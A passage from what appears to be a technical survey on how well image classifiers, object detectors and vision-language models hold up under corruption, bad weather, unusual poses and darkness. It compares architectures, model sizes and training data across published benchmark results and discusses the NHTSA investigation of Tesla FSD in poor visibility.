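Many detectors have a neck between the backbone and the head that combines the backbone's coarse and fine feature maps. The first row of the table is Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a standard neck and head. The next seven rows each change one part of it to test which part matters, and the last two are complete detectors of a different design. The last column is the weather mAP divided by the clean mAP.

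| Detector | Clean mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness | Weather mAP | Retained in weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 | 25.1 | 67% |
| Backbone: ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.37 | 30.3 | 77% |
| Backbone: Swin-T (transformer) | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.94 | 34.2 | 80% |
| Backbone: PVTv2-B2 (transformer) | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.33 | 37.8 | 83% |
| Neck: PAFPN | 37.5 | 16.8 | −0.13 | 26.9 | 72% |
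| Neck: NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.00 | 23.8 | 63% |
| Head: Cascade | 40.3 | 18.2 | +0.02 | 27.8 | 69% |
| Head: Double-Head | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.62 | 30.4 | 76% |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.82 | 30.0 | 71% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.49 | 30.2 | 68% |

The backbone affects COCO-O scores most, as it did on COCO-C. Replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2 adds 8.5 points, and the same change adds 8.6 points to RetinaNet. No neck or head adds nearly as much on average, although in bad weather Double-Head helps about as much as the ResNet-101 backbone.

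The two detection transformers have some of the highest clean scores in the table but two of the three lowest values for effective robustness. Mao and colleagues conclude that such detectors generalise worst. In bad weather, the results don't support that conclusion, because DETR retains slightly more of its score than Faster R-CNN does with either the standard or the Cascade head. DETR's low average comes from the other groups, especially sketches and cartoons, where it scores below Faster R-CNN with the standard head despite a much higher clean score.

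### Why a higher clean score did not bring more robustness

A detector can score higher on COCO by extracting better features, which should also help with unfamiliar pictures, or by fitting COCO's own objects and boxes more closely, which may not. Several of the results look like the second kind of gain. Training for longer raised clean mAP but showed no trend towards greater robustness, which Mao and colleagues read as a sign of over-fitting to COCO. NAS-FPN, designed by an automated search for high detection scores, does better than the standard neck on COCO but worse on COCO-O.

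Mao and colleagues suspect two features of DETR's design, which could make it more dependent on the layout of its training pictures. First, DETR learns from the training data the "queries" that guide its search for objects, whereas older detectors start from a grid of boxes that people designed. Second, it learns to match each object with exactly one prediction, whereas older detectors match several. They did not test either idea and treat the cause as unknown.

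"Not more robust" here also means only that the gain is not much larger than the line predicts from the higher clean score. The Cascade head raises COCO-O mAP by 1.8 points, compared with a predicted 1.3, and anyone using the detector still benefits from the full 1.8 points.

Mao and colleagues also tested the effect of training by retraining YOLOX-S, a small one-stage detector, leaving out one kind of image alteration at a time. Leaving out MixUp, which blends two training pictures, lowered COCO-O mAP from 19.8 to 17.7. Leaving out random colour changes lowered it by only 0.3 points. This is surprising because random colour changes are the alteration closest to a change of light, though COCO-O has no separate group for dark or overexposed pictures.

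Pre-training the backbone on ImageNet-21K instead of the usual ImageNet raised Faster R-CNN's effective robustness from −0.41 to +1.20. Pre-training the whole detector on Objects365, a large detection dataset, raised clean mAP by 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for ImageNet-21K, but raised effective robustness only to +0.32. Using one self-supervised method to pre-train on the usual ImageNet pictures lowered effective robustness to −1.9.

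Adding repainted photographs to the training set, which had helped on COCO-C, raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O mAP from 16.4 to 20.4 and lowered its score on clean images by 0.7 points. Some of the gain may come from training on images similar to those in the test, since COCO-O contains actual paintings.

A detector built on EVA, a vision model with about a billion parameters, had the highest COCO-O score among 53 recent detectors. The most robust detector trained only on COCO and ordinary ImageNet was not in the top ten. Mao and colleagues warn that the top detectors may have been trained on pictures similar to those in COCO-O.

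### Objects in unusual poses

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) tested how well classifiers recognize an object that has turned while its background has not, such as an overturned bus on a level road. Rotating a photograph would turn both. They used computer models of 17 objects, turned each object around one of three axes, and drew it on three backgrounds, two that suited the object and one plain grey. They ran 38 classifiers on the resulting 27,540 pictures, which included views of objects from below and behind.

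On average, accuracy was 29.5 points lower for unusual poses than for objects within 10 degrees of upright, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The best classifier, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images. Its accuracy still fell by a substantial 14.5 points, and it made some errors that a person probably wouldn't, such as calling a tank turned by 90 degrees a shield. However, Abbas and Deny did not test people on the same pictures, and a few views, such as a jeep from directly below, may not show enough to identify the object.

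Classifiers did only slightly better when the object was turned within the plane of the picture than when it was turned in depth. Noisy Student, whose training had included rotated and sheared pictures, did very well when the whole picture was turned, but less well when only the object was. Weak classifiers did better when the background stayed upright, probably because they could still recognise parts of it, while the strongest did better when the background turned with the object, perhaps because an upside-down object in an upright scene looks inconsistent.

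Turning objects around all three axes and also changing their size lowered accuracy by between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and the best classifier fell to 75%. For most classifiers, Abbas and Deny could predict the result by multiplying:

accuracy on both changes ≈ accuracy when turned × accuracy when rescaled

A classifier that gets 80% right under each of two changes separately should therefore get about 64% right under both together. Pei and colleagues had found more failures than multiplying the accuracies would predict when they combined blur, brightness and shifts, so the rule doesn't hold for every combination.

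The 17 objects were drawings that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so Abbas and Deny repeated the test on photographs. They used about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a dataset of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than for the same kinds of object in ImageNetV2, and four classifiers trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. People walking around a chair rarely film it from underneath, so the drop in ordinary use is probably closer to 5.2 points than to the 29.5.

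A change in an object's size can hurt performance more than a change in viewpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to list the clothes in a photograph, without drawing boxes around them, using pictures in which the clothes appeared medium-sized. ResNet-50's mAP was 77.6 on similar pictures but 39.4 when the clothes appeared small. ResNet-152 reached 40.0 on the pictures with small clothes, and no training method did better.

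### Clear-day detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

A car's object detector may learn mostly from pictures taken on clear days. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors perform in bad weather. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. They then tested, with no further training, how well the detectors found cars, buses, trucks and people in real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection, ACDC. The table gives each detector's mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and the share of its clear-day score that it lost.

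| Detector | Clear mAP | Lost in fog | Lost in rain | Lost in snow | Lost at night | Mean mAP on ACDC | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 43.7 | 73% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 50.1 | 75% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 50.9 | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 45.0 | 80% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 19.2 | 69% |

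Night is the hardest condition for every detector, and fog has little effect. Faster R-CNN retains the largest share of its score, but YOLO11m still has a higher mean score in bad conditions, 50.9 against 45.0. DETR has the smallest absolute drop of the five, 8.8 points, but its score was low to begin with, so the small drop doesn't show that it is the most robust. All five detectors trained for the same number of rounds with the same learning rate, which may not have suited DETR, so its poor results are weak evidence about detection transformers in general.

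The comparison with clear weather doesn't isolate the effect of weather, because the clear-weather pictures come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, so the streets, cameras and traffic also differ. Faster R-CNN scores four points higher in fog than on clear days, and the published measure counts any improvement as a loss of zero. Fog is unlikely to make objects easier to find, so the foggy scenes are probably easier in some other way. Testing the detectors on clear-day pictures from ACDC would have helped to separate the effect of weather from the other differences.

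The night figure also depends heavily on a few large vehicles. Each of the four classes counts for a quarter of the mAP, but the night pictures contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars. YOLO11m loses 91% of its score on trucks at night, but 22% on cars and 35% on people. The overall loss of 54% therefore overstates how much worse the detector performs on most of the traffic, although a 35% loss on people is still dangerous.

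The detectors also differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A well-calibrated detector is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. For the YOLO models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. For Faster R-CNN it rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. This measure covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so a detector can score well and still miss many objects.

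### Aerial search in simulated disasters

Simulating the weather lets researchers test a detector on the same scene with and without it. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures, using nine simulated conditions, including smoke, dust, rain, motion blur and low light, at three strengths. The pictures come from two datasets. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high up, and SARD, taken from lower down, shows actors playing injured or lost people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each detector's confidence cut-off on clean pictures and kept it the same for the degraded ones, as a rescue team would have to.

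The table gives recall, the percentage of people found, at the strongest setting. Every condition in it except "clean" is simulated.

| Condition | HERIDAL: Faster R-CNN | HERIDAL: RT-DETR | HERIDAL: YOLOv11 | SARD: Faster R-CNN | SARD: RT-DETR | SARD: YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.5 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Motion blur | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 39.8 | 32.9 | 47.8 |
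| Smoke | 14.8 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 39.1 |
| Dust | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Low light | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On SARD, the three detectors lose at most about 11% of their recall in rain and all of it in low light. On HERIDAL, the same rain setting removes nearly all of their recall, probably because the streaks are larger. The program scales rain and blur to the width of the picture, and HERIDAL pictures are 4,000 pixels wide while SARD pictures are 640. The strongest motion blur is therefore 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD. Most people in both datasets are between 32 and 96 pixels in size, so the blur on HERIDAL can be longer than the person.

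The low-light result is more consistent. At the strongest setting, the program keeps 4.5% of the light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk, and adds camera noise and a blue tint. mAP, which needs no confidence cut-off, was also at most 1 out of 100, so a badly placed cut-off is unlikely to have caused the zeros. Two more training runs of YOLOv11 on SARD also scored zero. It is still unclear whether the darkness or the noise causes most of the drop.

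The darkest pictures still contain some usable information, since fine-tuning on the two milder levels of low light raised recall at the strongest level from zero to 18.8% for YOLOv11, 12.1% for Faster R-CNN and 5.9% for RT-DETR. Before fine-tuning, the choice of detector made no difference at the strongest level, but it mattered at the mildest, which keeps a third of the light. There, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people on HERIDAL and RT-DETR found none.

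*AegisBench* tests real bad conditions only with 300 night pictures from another drone collection, VisDrone. YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in them, and 4 after the extra training on simulated darkness. These pictures show lit city streets, which differ from SARD in more than light. There was no daytime test on the same streets, so the detector might have done badly there in daylight too. Still, the result shows that an improvement on simulated darkness may help very little on real night pictures.

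Smoke and dust reduce image contrast by almost the same amount at each strength, but YOLOv11 finds 39.1% of the people in SARD images with the strongest smoke and 5.8% with the strongest dust. Matching the severity of these two corruptions by contrast alone therefore does not make them equally hard for the detector.

Most of the failures were missed people rather than misplaced boxes. When a detector on SARD still found someone in a degraded picture, its box overlapped the original one with an average IoU of at least 0.77. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a human operator can notice a misplaced box, but a picture with no boxes looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has stopped working.

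### Driver assistance in simulation

In a car, a vision model's output affects what the camera sees next. A small steering error moves the car sideways, the next picture is slightly unfamiliar, and the error can grow. Tests on stored pictures can't show this, so Lambertenghi and colleagues took 32 of the 38 perturbations they had found in the literature and applied them to both stored pictures and live camera pictures. The stored pictures went to SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel. The live pictures went to DAVE-2, a small convolutional network that controls the steering and speed of a simulated car. They ran DAVE-2 in two driving simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

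SegFormer's score is the average IoU between its predicted regions and the true ones. DAVE-2's score is the percentage of drives it finished without leaving the road or running out of time, across ten roads and five strengths of each perturbation.

| Perturbation | SegFormer IoU | Finished in Udacity | Finished in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
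| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Defocus blur | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 94% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Shift | – | 20% | 64% |
| Change of scale | – | 70% | 46% |

Defocus blur lowers SegFormer's score more than most of the other changes do, but hardly affects the driving. Contrast shows the opposite pattern in Donkey Car. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks doing different jobs, so these results don't directly compare the two kinds of test. But results differ just as much between the two simulators, even with the same network design. Snow stops 70% of drives in one and 4% in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the differences to how the simulated cars move, but DAVE-2 was also trained separately for each simulator, on roads that look different.

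Training on perturbed pictures helped with weather that the simulator itself produced. On a new set of roads in Udacity, the share of finished drives rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 64% to 78% in clear conditions. The extra training also included new roads, so part of the gain may come from more driving practice. With only about 15 test roads, a single road changes the result by about seven points.

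### The investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes of Tesla cars in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian.

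In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, lists nine crashes linked to the problem, one of them fatal, and six more under review.

As of July 2026, the investigation was still open. NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on July 2, with answers due by August 12, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the front radar from two models.

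NHTSA is investigating FSD's vision model and also the function that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, this function either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla has since updated the function, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

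The agency also found that in each of a group of similar crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the closest the reports come to describing a detection failure, but it has several possible causes. Glare may have completely hidden the vehicle in the camera image, so that no detector could have found it. The detector may have missed a vehicle that a person could see in the image. Or it may have found the vehicle in some frames, but the software that links detections over time may have dropped it. A car can also crash after a correct detection if it brakes too late or the driver doesn't respond to a warning.

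The nine crashes also cannot give a failure rate, because the reports do not include how many miles the cars drove safely in fog or glare. The count may be too low, since NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. To judge the vision model alone, investigators would need the camera pictures and the detector's output from the seconds before each crash, and the same records from drives in similar conditions that ended safely.

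## Comparisons of architecture, model size and training data

A "more complex" model may have a newer type of building block, or more layers, parameters or detector components. People also call a model more advanced because it scores higher on clean images. These properties often go together, but not always. For example, DenseNet-201 has 40 more layers than DenseNet-161 but fewer parameters (19 million against 27 million). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 trained classifiers, including these two, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. DenseNet-201 did slightly worse than DenseNet-161 on ImageNet-C (31.6 against 33.6, where the score is 100 minus the mCE). The first author, Chang Liu, is a different person from the Liu of the second COCO-C.

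Downloaded models also differ in how their makers trained them. In the same benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 23.3 on ImageNet-C. The vision transformer ViT-B scores 34.3 if it trains on ImageNet alone and 57.5 if it first trains on the much larger ImageNet-21K. About two thirds of the 34.2-point gap between ResNet-50 and the higher-scoring ViT-B therefore comes from the larger dataset and any other differences between the two ViT-B training procedures.

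Image preprocessing can also change a model's scores. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reports that a variant of ResNet-50 scored 74.0% on clean images and 11.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified. With different preprocessing, the same design scored 80.1% and 26.9%.

### More layers and more parameters

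Larger networks usually do better on corrupted images than smaller ones in the same family. The table gives ImageNet-C scores from Liu and colleagues for small and large members of six families.

| Family | Parameters | Trained on ImageNet only | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-152 | 24M → 57M | 23.3 → 30.7 | – |
| T2T-14 → T2T-24 (transformer) | 20M → 61M | 46.8 → 52.0 | – |
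| XCiT-S → XCiT-L (transformer) | 45M → 180M | 50.1 → 50.2 | – |
| ViT-S → ViT-L (transformer) | 21M → 290M | 32.0 → 35.4 | 47.1 → 65.3 |
| Swin-S → Swin-B (transformer) | 47M → 84M | 45.1 → 45.6 | 50.6 → 56.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S → ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 48M → 189M | 50.5 → 55.4 | 56.3 → 63.7 |

XCiT does not improve with four times as many parameters. For ViT, the benefit of size depends on the training data. Going from ViT-S to ViT-L adds 3.4 points with ImageNet alone and 18.2 points with the larger collection. Swin and ConvNeXt show the same pattern, but less strongly. Liu and colleagues suggest that more data keeps a network from over-fitting, which would matter most for large networks.

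Across families, parameter count is a poor guide. VGG-19 has 137 million parameters and scores 11.1, while DenseNet-121 has 8 million and scores 26.6.

ResNets trained with a single recipe provide better evidence for depth. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained three of them for 300 passes through ImageNet, along with two sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. They report their ImageNet-C results as mCE, but the values look like plain average errors, not divided by AlexNet's. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scores 57.9, close to the 58.1% plain error that Mintun and colleagues report and far from the standard mCE of 76.7. Read as plain average errors, the results are as follows.

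| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Absolute drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 49.7% | 28.4 | 64% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 54.2% | 26.0 | 68% |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 59.2% | 22.9 | 72% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 57.2% | 22.7 | 72% |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 62.0% | 19.8 | 76% |

The deeper ResNets are more robust by both measures, whereas the absolute drop hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50. But each deeper ResNet also has more parameters, so the table can't show whether the depth or the number of parameters helps.

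In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of architecture and model size. They trained three large "supernets", from which they could cut out smaller networks of different shapes, and tested 600 of these networks for the effect of total size. Larger networks from the same supernet were more robust to what they call natural noise, which includes ImageNet-C. They then tested 600 more, varying one property at a time. Larger filters and larger input images had no clear effect on robustness to natural noise. They also found no clear pattern for the depth of the whole network, although a deeper last stage helped against adversarial attacks.

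Tang and colleagues also tested 49 standard architectures. In most architecture families, larger models were more robust, but this didn't always hold for MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, which are designed for phones and other small devices.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

Early comparisons found vision transformers much more robust than convolutional networks, but some compared an 86-million-parameter transformer with a 25-million-parameter ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters. After 100 passes through ImageNet, DeiT-S has a clean accuracy of 76.8%, against 76.9% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, DeiT-S has an error of 48.0%, against 57.9% for ResNet-50.

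However, DeiT-S had trained on heavily altered pictures, unlike ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues tried different training recipes for ResNet-50, and the best lowered its error to 52.3%. They conclude that the recipe is not the key to the difference, yet changing it removed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap. With the longer training in the table above, the gap between networks of similar clean accuracy is about three points (ResNet-101 against DeiT-S, and ResNet-200 against DeiT-B).

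Bai and colleagues' evidence that the architecture itself matters comes partly from distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce another's outputs. A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S had an error of 54.2%, 6.2 points higher than its teacher's, while a DeiT-S distilled from a ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3%, 6.3 points lower than its teacher's. They attribute DeiT-S's advantage to self-attention.

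The following year, two of the same researchers argued the opposite in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). The team trained convolutional networks with DeiT's 300-pass recipe and about as much computation as DeiT-S, and gave them features of transformers other than attention.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8% |
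| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2% |
| ResNet with a newer convolutional block | 80.0% | 47.7% |
| The same, with 16-pixel patches | 77.9% | 42.5% |

The last network first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches 16 pixels wide, as a vision transformer does. With this change, its error on corrupted images falls by 5.2 points, but its accuracy on clean images also falls, by 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues added layers to keep the amount of computation constant, so the improvement on corrupted images may not be due to the patches alone.

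Larger filters also helped, up to a point, and so did removing some layers. In one design, keeping only the first of three activation layers in each block lowered the error from 49.0% to 46.6%, but keeping only the second or only the third raised it above 63%. Combining the successful changes gave a network without attention whose error was 42.3%, slightly lower than DeiT-S's.

Tang and colleagues found yet another result. They trained all 49 architectures with nearly the same recipe, and the five most robust on ImageNet-C were all convolutional. But the recipe altered the training pictures only slightly, which suits convolutional networks better than transformers. The transformer ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% accuracy on clean images, against 76.3% for the convolutional ResNet-50. The table shows how much the recipe matters. Its scores again appear to be plain accuracy on ImageNet-C.

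| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Common recipe | 76.3% | 41.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Common recipe | 66.7% | 30.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Recipe designed for transformers | 75.1% | 41.5 |

When trained with a recipe designed for it, ViT-B/16 matches ResNet-50. Dropout alone, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised its ImageNet-C score to 40.5. Training every network with the same recipe is therefore not necessarily fair, because a recipe that suits one design can severely harm the performance of another.

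Pinto and colleagues instead used each network's own training recipe and compared recent designs, most of them pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with several features taken from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. They tested the networks on unusual photographs and drawings but not on corrupted images, so the ImageNet-C column in the table below comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested pre-trained versions of the same designs.

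| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-A | Sketches | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88M | 52.6% | 48.6% | 59.6 |
| Swin-B | 87M | 49.7% | 45.1% | 56.4 |
| ViT-B | 86M | 24.2% | 18.2% | 57.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196M | 58.2% | 50.1% | 63.7 |
| Swin-L | 195M | 59.5% | 48.9% | 61.3 |
| ViT-L | 304M | 47.1% | 46.0% | 65.3 |

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers are more robust overall. On ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt does better among the smaller networks and ViT among the larger ones, each by about two points. ViT-B's poor results in the first two score columns may not be mostly due to its design, since Liu and colleagues measured 44.5% for a pre-trained ViT-B on ImageNet-A.

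Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention stops a network from relying on shortcuts. They joined each handwritten digit to a photograph, so that either half was enough to give the right answer, and fine-tuned the networks on these pairs. Nearly every network still scored close to 100% when they swapped the photographs at random, but accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when they swapped the digits. Transformers and convolutional networks had both learned the digits, which were easier, and ignored the photographs.

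### A robust backbone inside a detector

Most detectors start from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Yamada and Otani, in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022), tested whether a more robust classifier makes a more robust detector. They built Mask R-CNN detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained to resist corruption, and an ordinary Swin-T, which is about the same size. The table shows the share of its clean score that each model lost, averaged over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions or over one group of them. For the last two columns, they froze the backbone and trained only the rest of the detector.

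| Backbone | Classifier | Detector, all parts trained | Frozen backbone, blur | Frozen backbone, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 26.5% | 44.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 15.8% | 23.6% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 9.1% | 21.8% | 29.3% | 11.3% |
| Swin-T | 15.1% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 10.1% |

Training a ResNet-50 classifier with DeepAugment and AugMix nearly halves its loss. When a detector is built on that network and the whole detector is trained, the detector's loss falls by less than a fifth. Swin-T is a less robust classifier than this ResNet-50, but a detector built on Swin-T is more robust than one built on the ResNet-50. Yamada and Otani suggest that further training can erase robustness stored in a network's weights but not robustness that comes from its architecture.

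That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate architecture. According to Liu and colleagues, Swin's usual training already includes most of the common tricks, such as MixUp and RandAugment, so an ordinary Swin-T is trained on more altered images than an ordinary ResNet-50. The losses are also much smaller than those Michaelis and colleagues found across five severity levels, which suggests that Yamada and Otani used mild corruptions. Their ranking might not hold in dense fog or strong blur.

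They also compared three sizes of Swin as detector backbones. Swin-T, Swin-S and Swin-B lost 18.3%, 17.0% and 17.5%, so the largest was no better than the middle one. For segmentation, they also varied the training data. When pre-trained on ImageNet, Swin-B lost 17.3% and the smaller Swin-S lost 15.8%. Pre-training Swin-B on the larger ImageNet-22K reduced its loss to 13.0%, and also using larger input images and attention windows reduced it only a little further, to 11.8%. As in the classifier results, the largest network needed more data to benefit from its size.

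### Open-vocabulary detectors

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever objects the user names in text. It has more parts than an ordinary detector, including a language model and a module that combines text with image features. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of these detectors to find out which parts matter for robustness. The table gives some of their COCO results under pixelation, which removes fine detail by shrinking a picture and enlarging it again.

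| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet | 55.0 | 28.4 | 52% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 69% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 (transformer) | 62.0 | 52.8 | 85% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-T | Swin-T | 50.4 | 30.1 | 60% |
| YOLO-World-XL | Convolutional | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% |

The three GLEE detectors share a framework and training procedure but use different backbones, so the differences in their results are good evidence that the backbone matters, though the backbones were also pretrained differently. GLIP-T and MM-Grounding-DINO-T have different heads and training data but the same type of backbone, and they retain similar shares of their clean scores. YOLO-World-XL has almost the same clean score as GLIP-T but retains half as much of it.

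Larger detectors tend to retain more of their performance on degraded images. Across all the detectors, total size has a correlation of 0.68 with retained performance under pixelation on COCO, 0.78 under simulated air turbulence and 0.77 under motion blur. The correlation with the amount of training data is weaker, between 0.35 and 0.42. But the small detectors tend to be convolutional and the large ones transformers, so some of the correlation with size may be due to the type of backbone.

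Pathak and colleagues believe that depth matters more than parameter count once a transformer is fairly large. Under turbulence and motion blur, Swin-L and EVA-02 are about equally robust. Both have 24 blocks, but EVA-02 has 303 million parameters and Swin-L has 195 million. Swin-B, with 87 million, is at most slightly less robust. The paper lists Swin-B with 12 blocks, but the standard version has 24, which would fit the depth explanation even better. Under pixelation, however, GLEE-Pro clearly beats GLEE-Plus despite their equal depth.

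The language parts made little difference. When Pathak and colleagues rewrote the text prompts to describe the picture as low quality, results hardly changed. The module that refines the backbone's features also seemed to add little, which agrees with the component tests on COCO-O. Corruption changed the features in the backbone's early layers the most.

They used this finding to improve GLIP-T for driving. They froze the detector, added 2.4 million parameters that adjust the backbone's features and pass information between its layers, and trained these on BDD100K's driving scenes. On Foggy Cityscapes, mAP rose from 21.4 to 28.2, compared with 26.9 when they retrained all 232 million parameters. Some of the gain must come from learning about street scenes in general, but the comparison has no version trained only on clear weather to show how much. The small addition also did less damage to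 performance on ordinary COCO pictures, where the score fell from 46.6 to 33.4, compared with a fall to 3.0 after full retraining.

### CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP learns from web pictures and their captions, and classifies a picture by choosing the class name that matches it best. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) tested 83 CLIP models and 127 other ImageNet classifiers on photographs labelled by how they differ from typical ones, for example in the object's pose or size. For each of ten such differences, it compared a model's accuracy on the photographs with that difference to the model's overall accuracy. CLIP models were more robust than the other classifiers to six of the ten.

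A later study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), lists the six as subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. CLIP models did worse than others on unusual poses and on objects partly in view. These results favour CLIP for distant objects, which look small, but not for overturned ones. The study's factors are natural differences between photographs, so its results are not direct evidence about blur, fog or darkness.

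Training data also affected robustness. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to some factors than those trained on WIT, another web collection, and less robust to others.

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and developers compress the large ones to run on phones and in cars. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters, with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL that has about 7.6 billion. On 100 examples that both models had answered correctly, each got three wrong after the pictures were moderately blurred. The larger model showed no measurable advantage, but with only 100 examples, the true loss for either model could be anywhere from zero to about seven percentage points.

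Erol also ran two other versions of Qwen on the same examples, all of which the compressed model had got right before blurring. The uncompressed 7-billion-parameter version got 97 right both before and after blurring, and a 3-billion-parameter version got 81 right before and 77 after. The compressed model's score could only fall, while the other two could gain on examples they had first got wrong, which makes it harder to tell whether compression reduces robustness and size increases it. The scoring was also lenient, because a caption counted as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference caption. A model could therefore misdescribe much of a blurred picture and still be marked correct.

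### What each kind of complexity predicts

Accuracy on clean images is easy to check before choosing a model, and it predicts robustness fairly well. Liu and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-C closely follow clean accuracy, and Pathak and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between a detector's clean score and the share of that score it retains on altered images. Clean accuracy is less useful for choosing between models with similar clean scores. For example, XCiT-S scores 0.8 points lower than Swin-S on clean images but 5 points higher on ImageNet-C.

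| Kind of complexity | Usual effect on corrupted images | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | Better within the ResNet family | DenseNet-201 scores below the shallower DenseNet-161 |
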